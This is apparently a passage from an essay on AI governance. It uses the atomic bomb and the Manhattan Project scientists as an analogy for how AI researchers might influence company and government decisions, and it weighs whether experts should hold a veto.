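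Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the analogy can still be useful. It gives researchers concepts such as deterrence, examples of policies that failed, and precedents for ambitious proposals like Bohr's. The differences may also explain why a given nuclear policy would not work for AI.

Most of the objections apply to copying nuclear institutions, such as the agency that inspects nuclear materials. They weaken a comparison of employees' power less, because ownership and secrecy are part of what is being compared. A more serious problem is that the atomic bomb is a single case. Historians cannot test whether a strike at Los Alamos or a petition that reached Truman would have changed what happened, so any lesson from 1945 needs support from other evidence.

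### What researchers could do differently

The evidence for acting early is fairly good. The Target Committee had chosen its cities a month before Franck's committee finished its report. Bohr, however, acted early and still failed. For AI, acting early would mean raising an objection before a company trains a model or signs a contract. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, so companies can change their plans at that stage.

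Researchers also need a way to report concerns without their managers being able to block them, as Groves did with the petition. An outside regulator or evaluator could provide one. Without it, individuals who speak up take a considerable risk. Astral Codex Ten warns that companies check how often each employee has opened a leaked document, and that someone who complains internally before going public is easy to identify. It recommends Psst, a non-profit that gives tech workers confidential legal advice. A better channel would make it harder for officials to claim that nobody had objected, though it would not make them agree.

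A specific request is harder to misrepresent than an undefined term like the Met Lab poll's "military demonstration". People at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting wanted debates about AI to name the system, its task and what control humans still had. A request to "give outside evaluators the same access as employees by 1 March" would be specific enough, unlike one to "take safety seriously".

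Formal authority has the strongest historical support, because Stimson used his to save Kyoto and Truman used his to stop further attacks. The equivalent for AI would be a company safety committee that could delay a release, or a regulator that could order a halt. Researchers could use their leverage now to obtain such powers, which might last after AI had made the researchers easier to replace. But authority helps only if the people who hold it want to use it for restraint, and Byrnes, who had plenty of authority, did not.

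### Who gave the researchers a veto?

AI researchers are unelected and have no obvious right to overrule an elected government. Teller made a similar argument in 1945 when he refused to help Szilard. Policymakers in Washington now complain that OpenAI changes its position under pressure from its staff, and a source close to the administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" the company.

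Experts can also benefit from the influence they seek. Matias (2026) discusses *Strange Stability*, a book in which the historian Benjamin Wilson argues that Cold War experts gained money and power by advising the government on nuclear weapons. Researchers who demand a role in AI policy may also benefit from having one, even if they are sincere.

Scientists can also be wrong. In 1954 a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the force that Los Alamos had predicted. In 1942 physicists had calculated that an atomic explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. Ord argues that no single nation, "let alone a handful of scientists", had the right to decide for humanity that this check was good enough.

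Giving every expert a veto would lead to many mistakes. Suppose 20 researchers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe model to be dangerous. The chance that at least one would veto it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. But the same problem affects companies that can release models without anyone else's consent. If five companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Ord recommends pooling judgements or voting, and gives an example from March 1939, when Fermi wanted to publish research on the chain reaction but gave way because Szilard and Teller opposed it.

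Researchers' lack of a mandate is also a weaker objection when they oppose a chief executive, whom nobody elected either, than when they oppose a lawful decision by an elected government. In 1945, a veto by the atomic scientists would have prevented attacks that 85 per cent of Americans approved of afterwards. Yet those Americans had not known that the bomb existed until it was used, and the people of Hiroshima had no vote. Researchers can more easily justify refusing to do the work themselves, or delaying a decision so that legislators and the public can learn what is at stake, than trying to settle the question permanently for everyone.
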